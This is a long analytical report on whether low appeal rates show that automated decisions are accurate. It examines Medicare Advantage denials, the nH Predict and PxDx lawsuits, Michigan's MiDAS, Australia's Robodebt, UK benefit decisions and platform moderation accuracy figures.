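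The 75% also comes from earlier years and includes payment denials. Combining the two types of denial in the 2022 study gives a fairer comparison. Payment denials outnumbered authorization denials by 13 to one, so the combined error rate is close to 18%, still far below 75%.

We can estimate *q*, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, from these figures. Of the 133 wrongful denials, insurers reversed 28 within three months, mostly after appeals. If all 28 reversals came from appeals, and nobody appealed the other 105, then 105 of the 925 unappealed denials were wrong, or about 11%. Sampling error in the 13.3% alone gives a range of roughly 7% to 18%. The estimate is rough because the appeal rate comes from KFF's data on the whole market, while the error rate comes from 15 insurers in one week.

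Even so, the estimate suggests that about one in nine unappealed denials was wrong, so it is a mistake to treat them all as correct. Insurers reverse 80% of appealed denials, but applying that rate to unappealed ones would overstate their error rate about sevenfold. By the same estimate, 37% of appealed denials were wrong, so appeals did pick out the mistakes to some extent, though most wrong denials were never appealed.

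The study's results are more favorable to insurers than most people would expect from the appeal figures. An insurer's claim that about 90% of its denials were right would fall within the confidence interval. That claim would be much harder to defend by citing the low appeal rate, because nearly four-fifths of the errors were among the denials that had not been reversed.

### Missing paperwork

In the example of 1,000 denials, insurers reversed 60, but only 28 of those had broken Medicare's rules. Insurers can argue that they denied the other 32 because paperwork was missing, and that doctors supplied it only on appeal.

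The inspector general's figures give this reply some support. In 2018, insurers overturned 86,193 of their 1.5 million authorization denials on appeal, or 5.7%. In the sample, half that share, 2.8% of denied requests, had met the rules and won a reversal. Chance could explain the gap, but only just, because 5.7% is at the top of the confidence interval for the 2.8%. Perhaps half of all reversals corrected a decision that was wrong on the original file. The others may have followed new documents or an insurer's decision to concede.

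However, the same study found that insurers sometimes blamed missing paperwork when nothing was missing. One refused a $3,674 request for Botox to treat incontinence and asked for records of the patient's previous use of the drug, which the doctor had already sent. In other cases, insurers wanted more test results, although the physicians found that the file already showed the patient needed the care. So even when an insurer reverses a denial after the doctor sends more documents, the denial may have been a mistake.

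If many patients win their appeals once their doctor sends the right document, many who never appealed might have won the same way. The inspector general's reviewers could judge only the records that insurers gave them, so they would count a denial as correct if the patient needed the care but the doctor never sent the proof. The error rate could be well above 13% if denials were judged by patients' true condition.

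For payment denials, the record of formal appeals misses many corrected errors as well as uncorrected ones. Formal appeals overturned 258,524 of 56.2 million payment denials in 2018, less than 0.5%. Yet in the 2022 study, 6.3% of payment denials were wrong and were corrected within three months. Most of these corrections probably came through contractual disputes with doctors and hospitals, or from insurers' own checks. An insurer could therefore have very few formal appeals even if its staff spent much of their time fixing mistakes.

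### Denials of care after a hospital stay

In June 2026, the inspector general published two studies of decisions that 19 insurers made in June 2024 about patients who needed further care after leaving hospital. According to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), these insurers had 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage.

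| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Most of these denials went unchallenged, but people appealed 36% of them, a much higher share than for authorization denials in general. This may be because a patient waiting in a hospital bed has an urgent need and the hospital wants to discharge them.

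The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that the biggest companies denied requests for the two costlier types of care more often than most of their competitors. Fierce Healthcare's *OIG* reports that Aetna denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealthcare 71%, compared with an average of 42% among the other 16 companies. Overturn rates for rehabilitation denials ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Such large differences suggest that at least some insurers were misjudging requests or appeals, unless their patients were very different.

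NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that makes decisions for several insurers, stands out in both studies. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation. It also handled half of all requests for nursing facilities. HHS OIG found that it denied 14% of these, compared with 11% for insurers that decided themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's nursing-facility denials, insurers reversed 97% of them. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials.

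The 97% reversal rate for naviHealth's denials is hardly higher than the average, so the problem was not confined to one contractor. NaviHealth must have issued a little under 60% of the nursing-facility denials. If people appealed those at the same rate as the other denials, insurers must have reversed about 92% of the appealed denials that naviHealth did not issue.

Insurers conceded these appeals but upheld most of their rehabilitation denials, which suggests that they saw their nursing-facility denials as harder to defend. A wish to protect their star ratings would not by itself explain the difference, because a loss at independent review would count against them in either kind of case. Cost could also play a part, because a nursing-facility stay is cheaper to concede than a long hospital stay.

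The inspector general wrote that the high overturn rate for nursing facilities "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". Finding out how many of those denials were wrong would require a review of patients' files like the one in 2022.

Winning an appeal did not undo all of the harm from the initial denial. KFF notes that the denial delayed care by five to six days on average, and that many patients have to pay a daily charge while they remain in hospital. Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of nursing-home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of everyone else's. The inspector general asked CMS to find out why, and to start collecting data on individual requests that identify the service and the contractor. CMS did not say whether it agreed.

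### The nH Predict lawsuit

NaviHealth's model, nH Predict, is at the centre of the best-known lawsuit over automated denials. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), the model compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. After Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for almost a year of further care until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff.

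The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Status Report* (2025) that UnitedHealth improperly delegated claims review to an AI model, letting it take over decisions that belonged to doctors. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the model's predictions. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the model to make coverage decisions.

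A target that tight would make it hard for staff to correct the model's mistakes, but it would not show how many mistakes there were. If the predictions were good, staff who followed them would usually be right.

The inspector general's 97% figure does not measure nH Predict's accuracy, because it concerns whether patients could enter a nursing facility, whereas nH Predict estimates how long they should stay. NaviHealth's record on admissions may still be a reason to distrust its other decisions.

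A court could also decide the case without establishing an error rate. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that the surviving claims are about whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. If software made them instead, the company could have broken its contract even if the denials were medically correct.

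The plaintiffs' approach to damages has the same feature. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they would not have paid as much had they known about nH Predict. A member could have overpaid in this sense even without a wrongful denial.

The evidence UnitedHealth must hand over may be more revealing than the verdict. In March 2026, the court ordered it to produce documents from its internal AI review board and records of how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that it must also identify the medical directors and care coordinators behind denials for 300 members. If those members were chosen at random, independent physicians could review their files and estimate how often the denials were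 wrong.

The order extends to records from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth began using the model. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* explains that the court relied on a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase could come from more wrongful denials or from stricter control of unnecessary stays, and the earlier records may help distinguish the two.

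The case is still some way from trial. In a September 1, 2026 docket entry in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (Elkins, 2026), the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. She also gave the plaintiffs another month to disclose their experts. Her earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. Under the same order, the trial can start no earlier than about December 6, 2027. Both dates could be pushed back, because in September she asked the two sides to propose further extensions.

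### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna is fighting a separate case over a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to the complaint, as Potter reports it, the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

Nobody can read a patient's file in a second, so the allegation, if true, means that the doctors who signed the denials did not really check them. The denials could still be correct. If the software rejects claims whose procedure does not match the diagnosis, as its name suggests, its accuracy depends on a correct list of acceptable matches and correct codes from the patient's doctor's office. One mistake in the list would cause a wrongful denial for every patient with that combination, and the doctor signing the batch would have no chance to notice.

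## What has been found in public benefits?

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people guilty of benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The software repeated the same kind of mistake across thousands of cases. Staff later reviewed more than 60,000 findings that nobody had appealed and reversed most of them. Their review gives an estimate of *q*, the share of unappealed decisions that were wrong, and it doesn't depend on guessing why people didn't appeal.

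### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Under Michigan law, a fraud finding requires an overpayment and an intentional, material misrepresentation or omission by the claimant. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, issued in 2020 by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, explains how the software was meant to establish both.

MiDAS began by looking for people who had received wages and unemployment benefits in the same quarter. The agency asked employers to list wages week by week. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the software would record $500 of wages in every week, making eight truthful claims look false. The agency determined that one plaintiff, Khadija Cole,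 had earned exactly $733.45 in each week of a three-month period.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. The software treated three of them, including "I needed the money", as proof of fraud, even if the claimant had denied any intent to deceive.

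MiDAS also treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. Because the system searched back six years, it often wrote to people who had long since stopped claiming benefits. It emailed them instructions to check their online accounts, without mentioning fraud. When letters came back undelivered, it kept writing to the same address. Federal inspectors found that most of the intentional misrepresentation cases they examined were based on the claimant's failure to return a questionnaire.

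The fraud notice went out through the same channels and gave people 30 days to appeal. A wrong address could therefore lead to a false finding and also keep the person from appealing it. This seriously weakens the assumption that unappealed decisions are wrong no more often than appealed ones, because the people MiDAS was most likely to misjudge included those least likely to hear about the finding.

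Some people did have a chance to respond. Someone logged into the account of the lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted neglecting to read the agency's letters in the account. But ignoring a letter is not evidence of fraud. When staff later reviewed the findings based on a failure to respond, they overturned all of them.

### The 62,784 unappealed findings

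In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled an earlier lawsuit by agreeing to review its automated findings. It decided to include every fraud finding from the period, and published the results that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Unappealed findings | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
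|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by software | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Started by software, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the combined total of 67,739. Even if all those appeals had succeeded, they would have shown only that the error rate was at least 7%. If we count every finding reversed in the review as wrong and every finding that staff upheld as correct, the error rate across all the cases was between 65% (if no appealed finding was wrong) and 72% (if all of them were).

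The 7% may be too low. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* reported in 2015 that the agency was taking 8,500 appealed cases back from the judges, who had a large backlog, for its own staff to review. That is more than the 4,955 in the official count. If all 8,500 were fraud findings from the same period and the agency left them out of both totals, people appealed about 18% of findings, which still leaves most unchallenged.

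It is harder to say whether appealed findings were wrong more often than unappealed ones. Judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, well below 70%, but the 41% covers all of the agency's cases, not just fraud. Of the first 7,328 cases that staff took back from the judges, they confirmed fraud in only 582, or 8%. This suggests that people with wrong findings were more likely to appeal, as we would expect, but about 44,100 unappealed findings also failed when checked.

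Michigan reviewed all the findings, so its results have no sampling error, unlike those of the federal programme that samples denied unemployment claims. But they depend on how carefully staff judged their own agency's work.

### The earlier 93% figure

Many accounts of MiDAS give its error rate as 93%. The number comes from an earlier review, which Michigan Public's *State review* describes as covering only some of the automated cases, but it was soon used for the whole system. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* and Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* both apply it to nearly two years of operation.

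The two results are compatible. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), staff reviewed more than 20,000 fully automated cases in 2016. If staff reversed 93% of those, and they were about half of the 40,195 fully automated cases, reversing roughly 77% of the rest would give the final 85%. Including the cases with some staff involvement lowers the rate to 70%.

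The two groups are hard to separate, partly because staff could complete individual stages of a case and used the same decision trees as the software when they decided on fraud. The agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May 2017, but 22,589 in August. It also estimated that only 14.8% of the findings might have come from "auto-adjudication" as the plaintiffs in the earlier lawsuit used the term, although by its August count, software alone had decided nearly two-thirds of the unappealed findings.

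The software may have referred different kinds of cases to staff, so we can't infer from the 85% and 44% that human involvement halved the error rate. But the 44% error rate does show that having a person somewhere in the process was a poor guarantee of accuracy.

### What a reversal established

By May 2017, staff had reviewed 14,454 of the partly automated cases and reversed 6,872. The agency published its reasons.

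| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter | 72% |
| The claimant provided new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% |

The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaged wages as evidence that someone worked in a particular week. Staff therefore reversed findings based on averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. A reversal in this group meant that the agency lacked acceptable evidence of fraud, but the claimant might still have misreported some weeks.

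The reference standard matters for the other groups too. If a claimant first explained themselves in 2017, the original finding might have been a reasonable reading of the file, though it was wrong on the full facts. If there had been no overpayment, the finding was wrong by any standard, because this kind of fraud legally requires one.

In August, the agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. If that is right, 70% of the unappealed findings in the review were wrong about fraud, but no more than about 35% were wrong about the overpayment. The error rate therefore depends on whether we count wrong findings that a person owed money or wrong findings that they lied to get it.

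The penalty for fraud was often larger than the benefits to be repaid. FOX 17 interviewed Terri Sims, who had collected $6,800 in benefits and faced a penalty of about $27,000. The agency withdrew the fraud accusation but still wanted the $6,800 back, and she was appealing that decision.

Some findings that survived the review may also have been wrong. Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, was living in a homeless shelter when the agency found her guilty of fraud. She won a late appeal in May 2017, after the agency had reviewed her case.

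### Penalties, refunds and the settlement

The penalty was twice the overpayment for a first finding under $500 and four times for larger sums. For one set of alleged overpayments, the agency demanded $4,706 from Cole and added an $18,824 penalty. Interest accrued at 1% a month, and the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

The fund that holds these penalties and interest had reached about $155 million by the time of the first review, according to Michigan Public. Legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The fund's early growth showed how the deployer of an automated system can gain from wrong decisions.

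The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million because of the reviews, but refunds are a poor guide to the number of errors. Among the cases reversed by May 2017, it owed a refund in only 13%, about 890 cases, and paid roughly $800 in each. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty.

A separate class action sought compensation for the wider harm. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings stopped, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that about 3,200 people joined, which is about $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency's review had covered 49,910 people, though not all of them would have had a claim.

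Claimants did less well in federal court. In the 2023 opinion *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), an appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the lawsuit. It noted that the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs questionnaires and notices, and that they could appeal at several levels before the agency took any money, months or years later. The court found that no clearly established law forbade the notices, but it did not decide whether they met constitutional standards. Its reasoning concerned the opportunity to challenge a finding, which a system can offer even if most of its findings are wrong.

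### Robodebt and averaged incomes

Australia made much the same mistake with annual incomes in its welfare debt scheme, popularly known as Robodebt. Christian Porter defended the scheme in 2017 by citing 276 complaints from 169,000 reviews. Kyrou (2024), an Australian judge, explains how it worked in the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*.

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the recorded income equally among the fortnights in that period. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits in the other 13, when she earns nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have been overpaid while she was out of work.

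The department asked people to explain such discrepancies. If they did not reply, or if it was not satisfied with their explanation, it assumed they owed the money and added a 10% fee. Under the previous system, compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious cases by hand and often asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the department's figure, sometimes with paperwork several years old.

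The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that the scheme's averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the rules for calculating income. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. The following year, it decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

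As in Michigan, the cancellations are limited evidence. They show that the department had no lawful basis for the amounts it demanded, but not how many people had been overpaid, because the government cancelled the debts as a group.

### "Less than 0.1 per cent"

While the scheme was running, the department defended it by citing how few appeals it had lost. Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018) reports the figures that officials gave to a parliamentary committee. Between July 2016 and March 2018, 450 people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that can make a fresh decision. The tribunal had decided 416 of these cases, leaving 265 debts unchanged, varying 10 and setting aside 141.

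Rachel Siewert, a Greens senator, said the department's loss of a third of the appeals should raise concerns about other debts. In SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*, a spokeswoman for the department answered that the debts set aside were less than 0.1% of completed reviews that had ended in a debt.

Siewert and the department both counted the same 141 decisions, but Siewert divided them by the number of appeals the tribunal had decided, while the department divided them by the number of all debts. For 141 to be less than 0.1% of the debts, there must have been more than 141,000 debts, so fewer than one in 300 had led to a tribunal appeal. In the earlier notation, the department's 0.1% is roughly *ar*, the lowest possible error rate.

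The spokeswoman also argued that the tribunal could consider fresh evidence, so a debt that it set aside might have been reasonable on the original file. She added that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had found it reasonable to ask people to explain discrepancies. The first argument is fair for some of the 141. The second applies to asking for an explanation, but most of the harm came from what the department did when it didn't get a satisfactory one.

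Siewert's figure would also have been misleading if anyone had used it as an upper limit on the error rate. The tribunal changed 36% of the debts it considered, but all the debts that relied on averaging lacked a lawful basis, except possibly in a few rare cases where the law allowed averaging as a last resort.

The overturn rate was so much lower partly because reviewers disagreed about the legal basis for averaging. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal made 431 first-level decisions that questioned it and about 114 that accepted it. In roughly one in five of these cases, a person brought a good legal argument to an independent reviewer who did not accept it. Some of the 265 unchanged debts may also have rested on better evidence than averaging.

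### Tribunal losses that did not change the system

Even a few appeals could improve a whole system if the deployer found and fixed the cause of each one it lost. In both Michigan and Australia, reviewers identified the underlying fault early, but the deployer kept using the system.

A Detroit Free Press investigation, reprinted in Government Technology, found that Michigan judges were describing problems with MiDAS by the spring of 2014. In April, one judge dismissed a fraud finding against a landscaping worker and blamed a "glitch" in the new system. The man had told the agency that he had quit his job, but the software had evidently not accounted for this. In July, another judge wrote that MiDAS could not read fact-finding information. Some records had not transferred properly from the agency's old computer, and the software could not read faxes that staff had scanned into a separate system.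 The agency kept issuing automated findings for another year.

In Australia, the department could keep its tribunal losses from becoming public by not appealing them. The tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish those decisions, but it usually published its decisions on second-level appeals. According to Kyrou, the department never appealed the rulings against averaging.

In one of those rulings, in March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the ruling, but the department kept using averaging on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected it. It did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases. When it lost another case, the internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to contest the loss because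 doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that this approach "shielded" the department responsible for welfare policy from bad publicity. It also cost the department little money, because accepting a loss meant giving up one debt while continuing to use the method that produced the rest. The 431 adverse decisions amounted to about one for every 880 people from whom the scheme wrongly took money.

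Some of the failure may have been neglect. The New Daily reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry she had not read a key tribunal ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions each, although her staff had other work. The inquiry also found that nobody had told the department's most senior official about the adverse rulings.

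The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials identify significant rulings and alert senior staff to them, and that the tribunal publish those with wider legal or policy implications. A new tribunal opened in October 2024 with a duty to publish such decisions, and its president must inform ministers of systemic problems. Kyrou believes that these duties would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017, but acknowledges that the department could have tried to avoid a ruling by settling the case.

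In August 2024, shortly before the new tribunal replaced it, the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating a different group of welfare debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) records that in October the department announced it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law instead. This time, the ruling was public and the department disagreed openly, so other people with similar debts can at least find out about it. The ombudsman also examined four agencies and found that they could do more to learn from tribunal cases, particularly the ones they settled.

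Robodebt's victims waited years for compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the government distributed about A$112 million in 2022 under the original settlement. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, lawyers for the victims appealed, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement in June 2026. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the court's judgment, calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". According to SBS News, about 125,000 people registered for a share, which averages A$3,800 each.

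### Britain's disability benefit

The British government has made a similar inference about Personal Independence Payment, which helps people with the extra costs of a disability. Officials decide claims after a contractor assesses the claimant, so this case can test the reasoning about appeals but not the accuracy of software.

In the late 2010s, the Department for Work and Pensions regularly answered criticism by saying that claimants had appealed only about one in ten decisions since the benefit began in 2013, and that tribunals had overturned about one in twenty. Critics pointed out that claimants were winning around seven in ten tribunal hearings. The figures are consistent because some appeals end before a hearing, when the claimant withdraws or the department concedes.

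The department calculated these rates as a share of all decisions, including those that gave people everything they had asked for. Suppose that half of 100,000 decisions gave claimants everything. If claimants appeal 10,000 decisions and tribunals overturn 5,000, the department can report an appeal rate of 10% and an overturn rate of 5%. Among the 50,000 decisions that left claimants something to dispute, the rates are 20% and 10%.

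Claimants must also ask the department to reconsider a decision before they can appeal, and the appeal figures leave out those who give up at that stage. Tribunal reversals exclude decisions that the department corrects on reconsideration or concedes before a hearing. Even without these complications, the error rate could have been anywhere from the department's 5% to 95%.

### Child benefit and travel records

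Errors can also be discovered without formal appeals. In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for roughly 23,500 families after travel records suggested they had left the country and not returned. The records were incomplete. For example, some parents in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the data showed a departure but no return.

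Families complained to HMRC and journalists, and the problem became national news within weeks. HMRC apologised and reinstated payments to thousands of families. It also changed the procedure so that staff would check tax records and give parents time to reply before stopping payments.

A count of tribunal appeals would have missed nearly all of these mistakes, because a parent could get the payments restored by sending proof that they still lived in Britain. The mistakes were also unusually easy to notice, since parents knew they hadn't left the country and could see that a regular payment had stopped. By contrast, many of the people accused through MiDAS were no longer receiving benefits, so they might not find out until the state took their tax refund.

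Some of the families who never replied had presumably emigrated and were no longer entitled to the money. Others may have missed the letter or struggled to find the documents. HMRC could not tell the two groups apart because neither had replied.

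## What has been found in content moderation?

Social media platforms make far more automated decisions about people than any insurer or welfare agency, and users appeal millions of them. Since late 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published estimates, based on samples of everything it removes, of how many removals are wrong. Comparing those estimates with the appeal figures gives a rough idea of how many mistakes go unchallenged.

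### How software removes a post

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the European Union in the first half of that year, describes three moderation technologies. Rate limits stop accounts from posting faster than a person plausibly would. Matching software compares new posts with text, images and videos that Meta has already judged to break its rules, and usually removes close copies. AI classifiers estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, even if it doesn't resemble known violations. They then leave the post up, show it to fewer people, remove it or pass it to a human reviewer. Automation accounted for 19.3 million of the 23.8 million posts that Meta removed, excluding ads and Marketplace listings.

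If a reviewer wrongly adds a news photograph to the list, the matching software can remove every copy that anyone uploads. The number of errors a classifier makes depends partly on how confident it must be before it acts. If Meta lets it remove posts that are 70% likely to break the rules, rather than requiring 90%, it will catch more harmful posts but also delete more innocent ones.

Someone whose post is deleted can appeal if the platform tells them about the deletion. When a harmful post stays up, somebody else has to see it, report it and then complain if the platform rejects the report. If everyone in a group agrees with a racist post, it may never be reported. In the first half of 2025, people who had reported Facebook posts made 1.94 million such complaints, which led Meta to remove 190,000 posts (9.8%). For ads and other business content, 306,000 complaints led to only 803 removals.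 Either Meta was nearly always right to leave the ads up, or its second review repeated the mistakes of the first.

Meta also samples what people see on its platforms to estimate how much harmful content it misses. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after the company deployed large language models to find more of it.

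### What the Digital Services Act makes platforms publish

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post or account must give the user a statement of reasons, including the rule it applied and whether it used automation. All but the smallest online platforms must also send these statements, with personal data removed, to a public Transparency Database. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and they can take the dispute to a certified outside body.

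Platforms must also publish regular reports on the complaints they receive, how they resolve them and how accurate their automated tools are. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give the accuracy figures separately for each official language.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, so reviewers generally judge the platforms' mistakes by rules the platforms wrote.

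Platforms used to publish their reports in different formats. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) announced the first reports to use a common template, which cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports with their entries in the database. The first two columns of figures below count actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions. The other two are derived from what the platforms reported about their automated tools.

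| Platform | Actions in report | Actions in database | Removals that were wrong | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million | 4% | 48% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million | 3% | 27% |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million | 2% | 13% |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million | 4% | 7% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million | 6% | 5% |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million | 2.4% | 6.2% |
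| X | 20.9 million | none | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 30.0 million | 0.17 million | 13.7% | 99.9% |

A platform's report and the database should show the same number of moderation actions, but YouTube's report shows about 176 times as many as the database. Such gaps make an appeal rate almost meaningless. If LinkedIn's users had appealed 10,000 decisions, the appeal rate would be 0.25% based on LinkedIn's report and 6.7% based on the database.

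The records are also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no database entry as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its entries as manual, although it had apparently acted on the posts almost instantly.

### Three measures of accuracy

The last two columns of the table come from precision and recall, two measures that the template requires. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, so a precision of 96% means 4% of removals were wrong. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught. The template also requires accuracy, the share of all the software's decisions that were right, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone.

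Facebook reported that its software was 100% accurate, even though by its own figures it missed 48% of violations. Accuracy can be this high because most posts are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. Software that removed nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Software with Facebook's precision and recall would remove 520 of the violations, along with 22 harmless posts, and miss the other 480. It would be wrong about 502 posts, so its accuracy would be 99.95%, which rounds to 100%.

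Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same set of posts. With that precision and recall, software that faced 100 rule-breaking posts would catch 95, miss five and wrongly remove about six others. It would judge 95 of those 106 posts correctly, or 90%, and every harmless post it left up would raise its accuracy further. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries or used a different sample for each measure.

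TikTok's accuracy of 91.8% is almost exactly the lowest possible, given its precision and recall. That would make sense if TikTok tested its software almost entirely on posts that broke the rules or that the software had removed, while Facebook's test included a huge number of harmless posts. Comparing the two companies' accuracy figures therefore reveals little about whose software is better.

YouTube's recall figures are even stranger. Taken literally, they mean that its automated tools caught 15 of every 10,000 rule-breaking items, yet its separate figures for ads show the tools catching nearly everything. YouTube probably calculated recall differently for ads and for users' videos. Platforms now fill in a common template, but Trujillo and colleagues found that they still interpret its concepts differently.

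### Meta's samples

When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would loosen its moderation, it said that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeated the estimate, which excludes large-scale spam attacks. Few deployers have volunteered such a high error rate, but Meta had an interest in doing so because the figure supported its decision to remove less.

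Meta then reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the first quarter of 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the first figure. A fall in mistakes does not necessarily mean that decisions became more accurate, because a platform that removes half as many posts with the same error rate also makes half as many mistakes. Engadget reported that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in a single quarter. Appeals and restored posts also fell, but they would have fallen whether Meta made more accurate decisions or only removed fewer posts.

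Precision, the share of removals that were correct, can be measured without relying on appeals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was wrong.

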